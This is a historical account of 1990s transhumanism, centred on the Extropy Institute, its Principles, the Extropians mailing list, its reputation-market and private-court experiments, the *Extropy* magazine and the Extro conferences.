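# Transhumanism in the 1990s as a forum for nanotechnology, space colonisation and AI

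## What was transhumanism in the 1990s, and who started it?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and a fixed level of intelligence. Writers had explored the idea for decades, but it became a movement with a name and a forum only at the end of the 1980s, when two graduate students in Los Angeles started a small magazine called *Extropy*. During the 1990s the people around the magazine, mainly in California and on the early internet, argued about machines that could build objects molecule by molecule, the settlement of space, and artificial minds cleverer than any human.

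Transhumanists aimed to become what they called "posthuman". The Extropy Institute, the movement's first organisation, described posthumans in its *Transhumanist FAQ* in the early 2000s. They would no longer age, and their minds and emotions would go beyond anything human. They would still be imperfect, and capable of more good and more harm than people are now.

Most of the movement's written history comes from people who took part in it. The best-known scholarly account, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a later and broader body, in 1998.

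### The word and the groups before 1988

Bostrom credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, and dates it to a 1927 book. The Extropy Institute instead points to a 1956 essay by Huxley titled "Transhumanism". Both quote the phrase "man remaining man, but transcending himself", so they almost certainly mean the same passage, and the essay seems the more likely source because of its title. Huxley imagined humans realising new possibilities while remaining human, whereas the transhumanists of the 1990s wanted to stop being human, at least in the biological sense.

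A second source of vocabulary was F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030. In the 1960s he taught future studies at the New School for Social Research in New York. He used "transhuman" as short for "transitional human", someone whose habits and technology already link present-day people to posthumans. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he listed signs of being transhuman, including prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, and a rejection of religion and traditional family values. Bostrom writes that nobody ever explained why someone who has had a nose job and flies often should be closer to posthumanity than anyone else.

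FM-2030 had followers, but no general movement formed around him. Bostrom writes that in the 1970s and 1980s there were many small organisations, each focused on its own subject: life extension, space colonisation, science fiction, futurism, or cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them). He says these groups often had little to do with one another and shared some views but no common outlook. Some were very marginal. Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with a book in 1962, but few people signed up, and two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let the bodies in their care thaw.

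Transhumanism was less isolated than this suggests. In *California Dreamin'*, an essay on Californian technology enthusiasts, the historian W. Patrick McCray found "considerable overlap" between the people who promoted private space travel, nanotechnology and life extension, some of whom moved from one cause to the next. After leaving prison in 1976, Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs, began to promote space migration, intelligence increase and life extension together, which made up most of the transhumanist programme a dozen years later. Keith Henson, who co-founded the L5 Society to campaign for space settlements, later wrote for *Extropy* on how to "sell" cryonics.

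Bostrom may well be right about the organisations and McCray about the people. Individuals moved between causes, but the groups behind those causes did not necessarily want to be associated with one another. McCray also reports that Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist whose designs inspired the L5 Society, deliberately kept his distance from Leary. Until 1988 nobody had given all these causes a lasting shared name and a written argument for why they belonged together.

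### More, Morrow and the Extropy Institute

Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol in 1964, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and helped to set up the first cryonics organisation in Europe. In 1987 he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. There he worked with Tom W. Bell, who also wrote as T. O. Morrow. More told an interviewer that his new name expressed his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". In a cover story on the group, The Observer (1995) described taking an upbeat new name as the first step towards self-transformation.

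Morrow coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The Extropy Institute dates the word to January 1988, and the first issue of the magazine followed in August or September. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says 50 copies were printed and describes the contents as a wild mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration, uploading and alternative social systems. *Extropy*, Reboil's wiki page on the magazine, also lists early pieces on monogamy, psychedelics and anarchism. O'Connor's byline changes to "Max More" in issue 6, in 1990, which also has his essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy". The essay defined transhumanism in its modern sense, as a class of philosophies "that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition".

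Sources disagree about when the two men turned the magazine into an institute. The Extropy Institute itself has given 1988, More's biography at the debating series Munk Debates gives 1990, and Bostrom gives 1992.

Documents from the period point fairly clearly to 1992 as the year Extropy Institute was founded. Reboil's list of the magazine's issues includes a piece by More in issue 9 headed "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches". A message to the group's email list, *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article* (1998), dates issue 8 to winter 1991–92, and the Internet Archive catalogues *Extropy* issue 10 under 1993, so the launch notice must have appeared between them. A statement of principles dated 7 August 1992, reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, names More as the institute's Executive Director. More's *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information* (1997) describes the institute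 as "founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the Extropy journal".

The institute was therefore founded in 1992. The August document is a third party's copy, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence. The earlier dates were probably counted from the magazine in one case and from the 1990 essay in the other. According to More, the Extropians email list began in 1991, before the institute that ran it. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, he recalled that two graduate students had started the institute with no money.

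### The Extropian Principles

Extropianism was More's version of transhumanism, and he set it out in a short document called the Extropian Principles. The two founders published an "Extropian Declaration" in issue 5, and the first version of the Principles followed in issue 6. More revised them throughout the decade. The Extropy Institute later explained that he wrote them because older philosophies of life had little to offer people who would soon be able to change their own bodies and identities.

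The term "extropy" caused some confusion because More's early definitions called it a measure of intelligence, information, energy and so on, which implied that it could be quantified. In December 1996, in *The current definition of "extropy"*, he warned the list against this kind of "pseudo-precision" and said the word was a metaphor for the things extropians valued. The definition in version 3.0 of the Principles, which he published two years later, no longer included the word "measure".

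The versions of 1995 and 1998 show how far the doctrine moved.

| Version 2.6 (1995) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society |
| | Self-Direction |
| | Rational Thinking |

The initials of the older five principles can be rearranged to spell "Best do it so!", a mnemonic from *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. The top row covers indefinite lifespans, greater intelligence and expansion into the universe. It hardly changed apart from its title, and the two principles on remaking oneself and on using technology to do it hardly changed either.

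The politics did change. "Spontaneous order" is the idea from free-market economics that order can arise, as prices do in a market, from many people each pursuing their own plans with no one in charge. In version 2.6, More treated the free market as the embodiment of this principle and wrote that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of dispersed power.

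That passage is missing from version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, where More (1998) asked only for an open society that protects free speech, experiment and the freedom to leave. He said he was not attached to any particular economic structure, and that Extropians could pursue their goals under many social orders, though not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian ones. Some edits were small. In 1995 More had "no use for" central control by self-proclaimed experts, which he narrowed in 1998 to *coercive* central control. He also changed "market-mediated" environmentalism to "non-coercive" and cut an attack on environmentalists who he said hallucinate catastrophe.

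Replacing Spontaneous Order took him more than two years. In 1996 More told the list that he would replace it with "Self-Ownership", and that deciding what to do about it had delayed the new version. That would have changed the label more than the politics, since in September 1996 he counted free markets and spontaneous order among the components of self-ownership. The institute's statement of November 1997 listed both principles. In September 1998 More posted a first draft of version 3.0 and asked subscribers to scrutinise it, but he did not announce until 21 October that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order. He thanked ten people, including Bostrom, for comments on the drafts.

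Bostrom reads the change as More distancing himself from an originally libertarian creed. The two texts partly support him. More had made extropianism somewhat more open politically, but it still excluded people who wanted the state to steer technology. His reading list for version 3.0 still recommended Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without government, alongside Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Several years later, the Extropy Institute still held that extropians generally preferred markets to government control and that none of them could be a socialist.

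### Four technical ideas

Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place molecules precisely where a design requires them. Drexler set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave the engineering analysis in *Nanosystems* (1992). He also co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. His supporters cited living cells as proof that molecular machinery can work, since bacteria copy themselves in minutes and trees build large structures out of air, water and sunlight. They hoped for a desktop factory that could make almost anything physically possible, including another desktop factory. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is much less ambitious and has little to do with Drexler's proposal.

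Uploading means copying a mind from a brain to a computer. Bostrom breaks it into three steps. The first is to scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it to automated microscopes. The second is to use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, and combine that with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. The third is to run the result on a powerful computer. If it works, the upload has the original person's memories and personality and can live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about the philosophical question of whether the original person would have survived.

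A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. The argument that one might arrive suddenly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

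The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the name "singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. The reasoning is that we can predict what people will do because we are people, but can't once something much cleverer is making the decisions. In 1993 Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. People often use the word more loosely for any very abrupt change caused by self-improving AI. Many transhumanists expected no such break, and some thought the concept useless.

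### Why one group cared about all of them

Transhumanists discussed nanotechnology, space colonisation, AI and uploading together because each seemed to make the others possible. Molecular machines could map a brain for uploading and build computers millions of times denser than those of the day, fast enough to run the upload or an artificial mind. They would also make space travel cheap. A superintelligence could in turn do the design work that molecular machines required. More argued in the Principles for leaving the Earth because space offered the energy and raw materials a civilisation would need to keep growing. Bostrom also warns that molecular factories could produce vast arsenals very quickly.

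Many extropians also had a personal stake in nanotechnology because they had signed up for cryonics, and freezing damages tissue in ways that no existing medicine can repair. In the Extropy Institute's FAQ, Dave Krieger argued that a molecularly precise technology should be able to repair this damage, along with whatever had killed the patient. He thought the chance of revival was small but far better than after burial, when it is zero. For those who had signed up, survival could depend on progress in nanotechnology, and any treatment that slowed ageing would give them more time to wait for it.

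The weakness of linking these hopes was that a reader who thought Drexler's machines unworkable also had to lower their expectations for cheap spaceflight, brain scanning and the revival of frozen patients. Bostrom answered in 2005 that transhumanism does not depend on the radical technologies, because drugs, genetic screening and better prosthetics could change the human condition a good deal by themselves. *Extropy* covered both kinds of technology. According to Reboil's list, issue 14 had an article on tiny uploaded minds and another on what would come after Prozac.

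## How did the Extropians mailing list work?

People argued about these ideas far more by email than in print. In August 1996, when the Extropians list was about five years old, More recalled that Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, had started it and soon handed it over to others. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who posted there for many years, wrote in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he had joined in August 1991 and still had some of the earliest messages.

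*Privacy and E-Lists*, a guide on Roger Clarke's website, explains that when someone sends a message to an email list's address, software sends a copy to everyone on the list.

### Joining, posting and replying

In 1992 people joined the list by writing to a "-request" address at MIT, which then hosted it. From about 1995 the list ran on Majordomo, an off-the-shelf program that processed commands sent by email. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, told people to send it a message containing only "subscribe extropians" and their own address. To leave, they sent the same message with "unsubscribe" as the first word.

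New subscribers received a long welcome message with the rules and a reading list, and then every message posted to the list. The software altered each message so that replies went to the whole list by default, and subscribers had to type in a person's address to answer privately. By convention, people copied the passage they were answering, marked each line with a ">", and wrote their reply underneath. In the welcome message of October 1996, More and the list's manager, David McFadzean, asked subscribers to quote only a couple of lines. They also encouraged tags in the subject line, such as PHIL for philosophy, and required META for posts about the list itself.

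People could start a new thread, a chain of messages on the same subject, by changing the subject line. *extropians by date* (1999), an index page from the archive, lists a hundred consecutive messages from late 1999. In one of them, Robert Bradbury, a frequent poster, answered a discussion of genetics, nanotechnology and programming under the new heading "Preventing AI Breakout". The new thread accounted for nine of the hundred messages, from seven people. About 40 of the others had subject lines that could be traced to an argument over "religion bashing", which had by then branched into reincarnation and the physics of mysticism.

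Threads broke easily because the archive software grouped messages by the exact wording of the subject line. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: META: List Focus*, complained that one reply had gone missing from its discussion because the writer had not copied the subject line literally. Digests, which bundled many posts into one email for subscribers who did not want dozens of separate ones, made this worse. In *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, some threads have headings that don't identify the topic, such as "extropians-digest V5 #213", presumably because people replied to a digest and left its title in place.

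Subscribers could also filter the posts they received. In 1993 the list ran on its own software, written by Harry Shapiro and Ray Cromwell, an engineering and mathematics student. If a reader sent the command "::exclude" with someone's address, the server would stop forwarding that person's posts. Readers could also ask for certain topics only.

### Quick and open, within limits

Discussion moved much faster on the list than in a journal. A year's subscription to *Extropy* bought three issues, so a reply there could take months. One morning in June 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, protested on the list that nobody had archived the early discussions. Max More answered him the same evening.

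The list had no referees, and nobody needed a degree or an academic position to take part. *Introduction* (Cherrington, 1996) is a typical newcomer's first message. Wade Cherrington had read about the Extropians in *Wired* and followed them for two years before writing. He listed his interests, from cosmology to jazz fusion, but no qualifications. He was also writing a small program for designing molecular parts, and he immediately posted two more messages on specific topics.

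The early list was for some time private, open only to the institute's members and other paying subscribers, most of whom already knew each other, according to *META* by Greg Burch, a lawyer and director of the institute (Burch 1998). Even after the fee was dropped, the welcome message warned that the list was not for "debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect others to refute them and then ignore them. The message included advice from Finney, who thought that defending government or death on the list wasted everyone's time.

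In effect, the list selected people for agreement instead of credentials. This let subscribers discuss the details of nanotechnology, for example, without first defending the whole idea. But it also discouraged the people most likely to find a mistake in the premises. More seems to have recognised this problem, because in May 1998 he announced a split. *META* (More, 1998) described an open list on which anyone could question anything, including "the basics", and a second list for paying members who wanted to get on with the work.

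Subscribers kept complaining about noise on the list. Bradbury said in 2001 that he had stopped reading it by email at least a year earlier, and that friends he sent there soon left. Atkins (2001), in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, blamed newcomers and "trolls", people who post to provoke, for making one of his favourite lists almost unusable. Both men were regulars comparing the list with their memories of it, so their complaints are better evidence that they were annoyed than that the list had declined.

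### The cypherpunks

Many of the stranger things the Extropians tried on their list came from an interest they shared with the cypherpunks, a group formed in 1992 around cryptography, digital cash and anonymous communication. Tim May, who wrote much of the cypherpunks' best-known material, posted very actively to the Extropians list. At Thanksgiving, when the new group had about a hundred subscribers, May (1992) introduced it to the Extropians in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)* and said that "several Extropians" were already active in it. Finney and one other person had just built the group's first remailer, a server that forwards email without revealing the sender. Metzger also belonged to both lists.

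The two groups differed in what they argued about. May told the Extropians that cypherpunks almost never argued about politics, and joked that this might seem alien to them. Fewer people also read both lists over time. In January 1996, May guessed that perhaps a dozen of his readers on the cypherpunks list were still on the Extropians list.

Giulio Prisco, a long-standing subscriber, argues that Bitcoin grew out of these discussions. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, he points out that Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction, and that Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who had both proposed similar currencies, took part in the list's technical discussions of cryptography. This overlap does not show which list the ideas came from, since the same people could have worked them out among the cypherpunks. Prisco also suspects that Bitcoin's unknown inventor read the Extropians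 list, but this is only a guess.

### Private courts and a market in reputations

Between 1992 and 1994 the Extropians tried to solve their list's noise problem with the kind of institutions they recommended for society. The fullest account is *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (May, 1997), but it is not neutral, because May wrote it to talk the cypherpunks out of similar schemes. He was also writing from memory, having left the list in January 1994.

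The most ambitious was the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEX, which opened in 1993. Participants received an allotment of a play currency called thornes, which they used to trade shares in subscribers' reputations, or in topics and claims about the future. In principle, readers could use share prices to judge whose posts were worth reading. According to Moneyness' *The bootstrapping of Thorne, Magic Money, and Cyberbucks* (2017), between twenty and thirty reputations acquired a positive price, as did the currency itself. People sold old books for thornes and made bets in them, and a dollar bought between 100 and 1,000 thornes.

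May found the market "incredibly easy to manipulate". He spent his thornes on shares in himself, which pushed up their price, and then bought another subscriber's unwanted thornes for $15. At the rates Moneyness gives, $15 was worth between 1,500 and 15,000 thornes. In May's own example a share price rises from 15 to 110, so a few dollars could move prices a long way. He had the largest portfolio on the exchange when he left.

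Finney recognised early on that a share in somebody's reputation paid no dividend and gave its owner no claim on anything, so its price depended only on the whims of other buyers. He predicted that "the market will surely collapse, because there is nothing to support it", and the exchange closed in 1994.

Cromwell (1993), in *Re: META: Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!*, made a proposal that might have helped. Subscribers would pay $5 to $10 a year and each receive an account of electronic money. They would spend it on digital postage for their posts and on other list operations, and could trade the rest on HEX. The list's services would then have backed the currency, but share prices would still not have been tied to the quality of people's posts. Cromwell called the plan just an idea "on the table", and the subscription fee is the only part that May mentions the list adopting.

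The Extropians also tried a "polycentric" legal system, in which several private bodies compete to settle disputes and no single authority stands over them. A subscriber with a grievance could file suit with one of these bodies. But anyone could found one, so May set up a justice system with himself as the only member and was bound by no other. He thought this was the most absurd of the experiments. By his account, the schemes also took up a lot of the list's time, as people debated their design and then posted off-topic messages to look for loopholes in them.

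The list's later rules were fairly ordinary. By 1996 the list administrator acted as judge, an adjudicator heard appeals, and subscribers who answered an insult in public were also breaking the rules. Burch's rules of August 1998 made expulsion the "sole prerogative" of the institute. Complainants had to identify the offending message and certify that they had tried to settle the matter privately. The losing side could appeal to a panel of members who held no office, if the institute could convene one.

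This was to some extent a retreat from spontaneous order. A libertarian could still defend it, because Burch based the institute's authority on its ownership of the list, and an owner may set rules for guests who are free to leave.

The list tried at least twice to limit how much a person could post. May says the quotas attempted around 1993 were worse than the problem they were meant to solve. Lee Daniel Crocker, a subscriber, defended another limit in 2002. He called it a poor measure of quality but "better than none", since people who write many messages a day often write fluff. Shiobara (2002), in *Re: META: List Overposting*, replied that another list he belonged to carried about as many messages without moderation and did very well.

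### How much they wrote, and who wrote it

The public archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which describes a search tool for the archive. That averages 65 messages per author and about 45 a day. The daily average was probably closer to 50, since the archive begins in July 1996 and the original list ended in 2003, a span of about seven years.

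The average of 65 per author is a poor guide to how much any one subscriber posted. The hundred messages from late 1999 came from 29 people. The five busiest wrote 53 of them, the busiest wrote 15, and 16 people wrote just one each. A hundred messages is only about two days' traffic, so another two days might have had a different top five. The general pattern fits *List sociograms* (Sandberg, 2002), in which Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and a regular on the list, mapped who answered whom. He describes a small core of people who posted heavily and mostly answered each other, then a ring of regulars, then a "halo" of occasional posters.

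Sandberg did not think the core ran the list. Some of the most influential people, including Burch, were outside the core, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick nearly always ended up in the middle of the maps. Broderick and Sandberg each posted once in the 1999 sample, so counting messages is a bad way to find out whose ideas mattered.

Activity on the list nearly stopped in the mid-1990s. James Wilson forwarded its statistics for late May and early June 1994 to the cypherpunks list, telling May, a former Extropians subscriber, how quiet it had become since he left. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994) records 24 messages from 21 people, of whom 18 wrote once and three wrote twice. Posting was spread this evenly because hardly anyone was arguing. The heading covers twelve days, but the compiler divided by seven to get the daily averages, so the true rate was either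 two or about three and a half messages a day, depending on which period is correct.

| Period | Messages a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 1993 | More than the cypherpunks list | May's recollection |
| May–June 1994 | 2 to 3.4 | The list's own statistics, forwarded by Wilson |
| January 1996 | Under 1 | What May had heard |
| January 1997 | About 40 | What May had heard |
| August 2000 | 53 | 1,633 messages in *Extropians By Subject* |
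| November 2001 – February 2002 | About 60 | Shiobara's count from the archive |

May blamed the collapse partly on the subscription fee, which the institute had introduced to help pay for the computing that the list's special features needed. The fee probably did put people off. But *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May, 1996) reports that May and Metzger had both left by early 1994, and a list that depends on a few heavy posters can fall silent when two of them leave. Dropping the fee did not revive the list immediately. According to Burch, the fee was gone by the summer of 1995, but in January 1996 May was still hearing of days without a single message.

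The list recovered during 1996. That July it moved to a new server under McFadzean, and More noted that posts were now appearing in an archive. It is hard to say whether the archive brought people in, since the web was growing quickly at the same time.

By 2000, reading the whole list took a lot of time. Messages in the 1994 statistics averaged about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words including quotations. If later messages were about as long, 50 a day came to 20,000 words, or a full-length novel every four days.

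### The missing years

Subscribers to the early list agreed not to store or publish each other's messages without permission. One subscriber, in *Re: PR disasters* (2000), thought the rule was mostly meant to let people speak freely without fear that their words would cause them trouble later. Max More confirmed that one reason was to keep opinions from reaching employers. In August 1996 he wrote that the list "has always been private, but now it's not", and by October the welcome message warned newcomers that their posts would appear in a public archive.

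More's message shows that posts from late 1996 and 1997 were public, although it is sometimes said that everything before 1998 was private. Including them in copies of the archive therefore breaks no promise. McFadzean (2002), in *ANNOUNCE*, likewise describes the institute's archive as complete from July 1996 on. The list ran for about eight and a half years of the 1990s, and the public can read the last three and a half. Those years include the long debate of September 1998 about Vinge's singularity, but not the period when the Hawthorne Exchange was open.

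The early messages are unpublished but may still exist. Finney wrote in 2006 that much of the discussion had been lost because of the policy of "quasi-secrecy", but More had told Yudkowsky in 1999 that he had practically all of it and believed at least a couple of other people did too. Publishing the messages properly would require permission from everyone who wrote them.

A few early posts survive because someone forwarded them elsewhere. May's Thanksgiving message and the June 1994 statistics both reached the cypherpunks list, which had a public archive. The posts that survive this way are therefore probably weighted towards cryptography and the running of mailing lists, and are a poor guide to what the Extropians were saying about nanotechnology or AI.

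This limits what historians can claim about the list. They can show that somebody posted an idea after July 1996, or that it appeared in *Extropy* or at a conference before then. Without the private messages, nobody can show whether subscribers discussed an idea in 1993, before anyone had published it, or check how good the early discussion was. Finney remembered it as among the most dynamic exchanges he had ever known. The subscriber who wrote in 2000 also called those days "heady and exciting", but doubted that they were a golden age and rated them as equal to many of the list's best later periods. Both accounts are insiders' memories, though the second writer had the later discussions fresh in mind for comparison.

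The public record has a smaller gap at the other end. A subscriber at the time says that the list ran into technical trouble and restarted on a new platform as extropy-chat, with many of the same people. The official archive of extropy-chat begins in October 2003. Wei Dai's copy of the old archive includes a conference notice of 11 April 2003, Hughes's *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, so the gap can't be much more than six months, though one estimate puts it at a year and a half. With extropy-chat added, the search tool covers 256,000 messages over twenty years. The later years average a little under 30 messages a day, well below the old list's average. The list also outlived the institute that had run it. Vita-More (2006) reported the institute's closing to the list's subscribers in *ANNOUNCE*.

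## What did the magazine and the conferences add?

*Extropy* is the best public record of what extropians thought during most of the years missing from the list's archive. Issues 8 to 17 appeared between the winter of 1991–92 and 1996, while most of the emails were still private, and Reboil links to an online archive of the magazine. The magazine is probably tidier than the emails, because More chose what to print. He told a reporter that everything he printed had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility".

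### From 50 photocopies to the web

More and Morrow photocopied 50 copies of the first issue and gave them to "whoever would take them", as More recalled on the list. By the end they were printing about 4,000, according to More (2001) in *Extropy magazine*. He added that the magazine was the main way for people with these interests to contact one another before the web became widespread.

Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* says the magazine had "several thousand subscribers", which is probably too many. Some of the 4,000 copies went out through distributors, and the institute was much smaller. McClellan's Observer cover story, *The Tomorrow People* (1995), reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. Even if many copies went unsold, the magazine probably reached more people than the list did.

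*Extropy* never had much money. Its writers worked unpaid. Max More edited and produced the magazine and chased distributors for payment. For part of that time he was a full-time employee of the institute, on what he called a "pitiful salary". *Wired*, by contrast, advertised its launch on the sides of Los Angeles buses. Subscribers to *Extropy* were promised three issues a year, but it published 17 in eight years, or about two a year.

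In March 1997 More announced that *Extropy* would move to the web with issue 18, due that July. The institute may have lost members as a result. More said in 2001 that paid membership had peaked while the magazine was in print and had never recovered, although far more people had heard of the ideas by then. After the move, members paid $30 a year for a newsletter and some discounts, while the list was free to everyone. By June 2001 a subscriber was complaining that the web version had not carried a new article for more than a year.

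### What was in an issue

Issue 10 of the Extropy Institute's magazine, which one archive catalogues as *Extropy n.2* (1993), came out in 1993 and ran to 47 pages. It opened with "Pigs in Cyberspace", three pages by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Finney followed with seven pages on how electronic cash could protect privacy. The longest piece was More's ten pages on "technological self-transformation". More borrowed Nietzsche's idea of the Übermensch, or higher human, but assured readers that this person would be benevolent and was "not the blond beast and plunderer".

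The same issue had an interview with Mark Miller, a programmer on the early hypertext project Xanadu, and an article on molecular computers by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. It also had Hall's one-page review of Drexler's *Nanosystems* and a four-page review of two books about Ayn Rand.

Issue 13, from about 1994, was more speculative. Szabo wrote on "the emergence of celestial civilization", and the economist Robin Hanson on what would happen if uploading arrived before other forms of machine intelligence. Hall began a two-part article on "utility fog", a proposed material made of tiny linked robots. The science fiction writer Charles Platt put two questions to extropians, and More answered him in the same issue. The issue also carried a joke advertisement for a device called the Galactomatic-1000.

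Much of issue 15 was about money. It had an introduction to digital cash, an article on its economics by the economist Lawrence H. White, and an essay by More on Friedrich Hayek's proposal to let private currencies compete with the state's. It also had forecasts of future technology by seven contributors, advice on melatonin, and an interview with the gerontologist Roy Walford about Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona where he had lived for two years.

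The magazine also taught readers about neural networks and related techniques through a series by Simon D. Levy, which began in issue 4 and reached its seventh part in issue 13. A reader with no background would have learned what a perceptron was by about 1990. Towards the end, More was attracting a growing number of academics. The last printed issue had an article on molecular robots by Ari Requicha, a professor of robotics, and others by a law professor and an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, More's old university.

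Some proposals moved back and forth between the magazine and the conferences. In issue 8 Hanson proposed "idea futures", a market in which people bet on whether scientific and other claims will turn out true, so that the prices reflect what informed people believe. At the 1995 conference McFadzean and two colleagues presented a working version on the web, and one of them wrote it up for issue 16. Getting from the proposal to a usable version took between three and four years.

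### The five Extro conferences

Extropy Institute held five conferences called Extro. Most of the programme details below come from *Conferences & Summits*, a page the institute compiled afterwards.

| Conference | Dates | Place | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 30 April – 1 May 1994 | Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995 | Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky |
| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997 | San Jose | Eric Drexler |
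| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999 | Berkeley | Max More |
| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001 | San Jose | Ray Kurzweil |

The institute's page wrongly dates the first conference "April 20 – May 1", which would have made it twelve days long. The correct dates are in *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94* (Whitaker, 1994), an invitation that Russell Whitaker emailed on the morning of the party.

At Extro 1, the extropians largely spoke to one another. Max More spoke on a theory of rationality, Bell on why anyone should respect the law, and Harry Hawk (also known as Harry Shapiro, who had co-written the list's software) on the past and future of the extropians' online community. The only panel was about how to stop extropianism from becoming a dogma. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist at the research centre Xerox PARC, gave a talk linking cryonics with cryptography.

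In 1995 Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, spoke on "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist". FM-2030 also gave a talk, and there were panels on art, the future of the internet and the idea futures market. The first day of Extro 3 covered the body and brain, and the second covered "future infrastructure". The second day included a panel, chaired by Minsky, on whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly.

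Extro 4 had a narrower theme, biotechnology, and a different kind of speaker. The invitation, Extropy Institute's *Extro 4*, listed Calvin Harley, chief scientist of the biotechnology company Geron, and Cynthia Kenyon, already well known for extending the lives of laboratory worms. Judith Campisi spoke on how cells age. These were working scientists describing their own field, and most had no obvious tie to extropianism.

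Two years later the mood was more political. The institute described Extro 5 as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of new technology, and its closing panel discussed how to overcome "bioconservatives and technophobes". It billed Burch, one of the panellists, as a "Luddite Tracker". Another panellist, the science journalist Ronald Bailey, covered the event in Reason's *Live from Extro-5*. He asked who in the audience of about 150 had heard of the precautionary principle, which their opponents invoked and which he explained as a rule that developers must prove a new technology safe before introducing it. Fewer than ten people raised their hands.

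Whitaker called Extro 1 the "first annual" conference, but the institute held only five in eight years. It is unclear whether the audience grew. A month before Extro 3, More (1997) reported in *EXTRO 3* that the conference had 63 registrations, far more than the previous one had at the same stage. He expected about 200 people from at least six countries. If that many came, attendance fell by a quarter between 1997 and 2001.

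### What the sessions were about

The programmes list 68 different titles of keynotes, talks and panels, excluding opening and closing remarks, banquet addresses and two presentations by cryonics groups. One panel, "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", appears under both 1999 and 2001. It almost certainly belongs to 2001, because Extro 4 in 1999 was about biotechnology and Bailey quoted one of the panellists, Marc Stiegler, joking about superintelligence at Extro 5 in 2001. The list seems to be complete for 1995, at least, since it has 13 titles for that year and More also gave the number of sessions as 13 in a 1997 information sheet.

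| Subject of the title | 1994 | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing, death and cryonics | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Law and economics | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| The internet and privacy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| AI and robots | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Changing bodies and minds | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Nanotechnology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Space | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
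| Other | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| All | 10 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 14 | 68 |

Someone else sorting the same titles would get slightly different numbers, especially for law and privacy, which overlap, but the main result would be the same. Nanotechnology, space and AI together account for eight of the 68 titles, compared with 16 for ageing and death. The gap is partly due to Extro 4, which supplied half the titles on ageing and death. Without that conference, ageing and death still lead by eight titles to seven.

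Talk titles are a rough guide to content, and they understate the attention given to AI and nanotechnology. AI had few sessions, but three of the five keynote speakers talked about AI or robots. Drexler's keynote, "How to be Cautious and Conservative", counts as "other" because its title names no field. The only title to mention nanotechnology was Bradbury's, on "biobots" and "nanobots" in medicine. The magazine gave nanotechnology much more room, and five of Hall's six pieces in it were about the subject.

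The institute named "gaining access to space" among its members' interests in its introduction to Extro 3. The conference's advance programme (More, 1997, in *EXTRO conference on the future*) lists a "Future Space Society Design panel" for the Sunday, with Burch, Crocker, Hanson, Morrow and Szabo.

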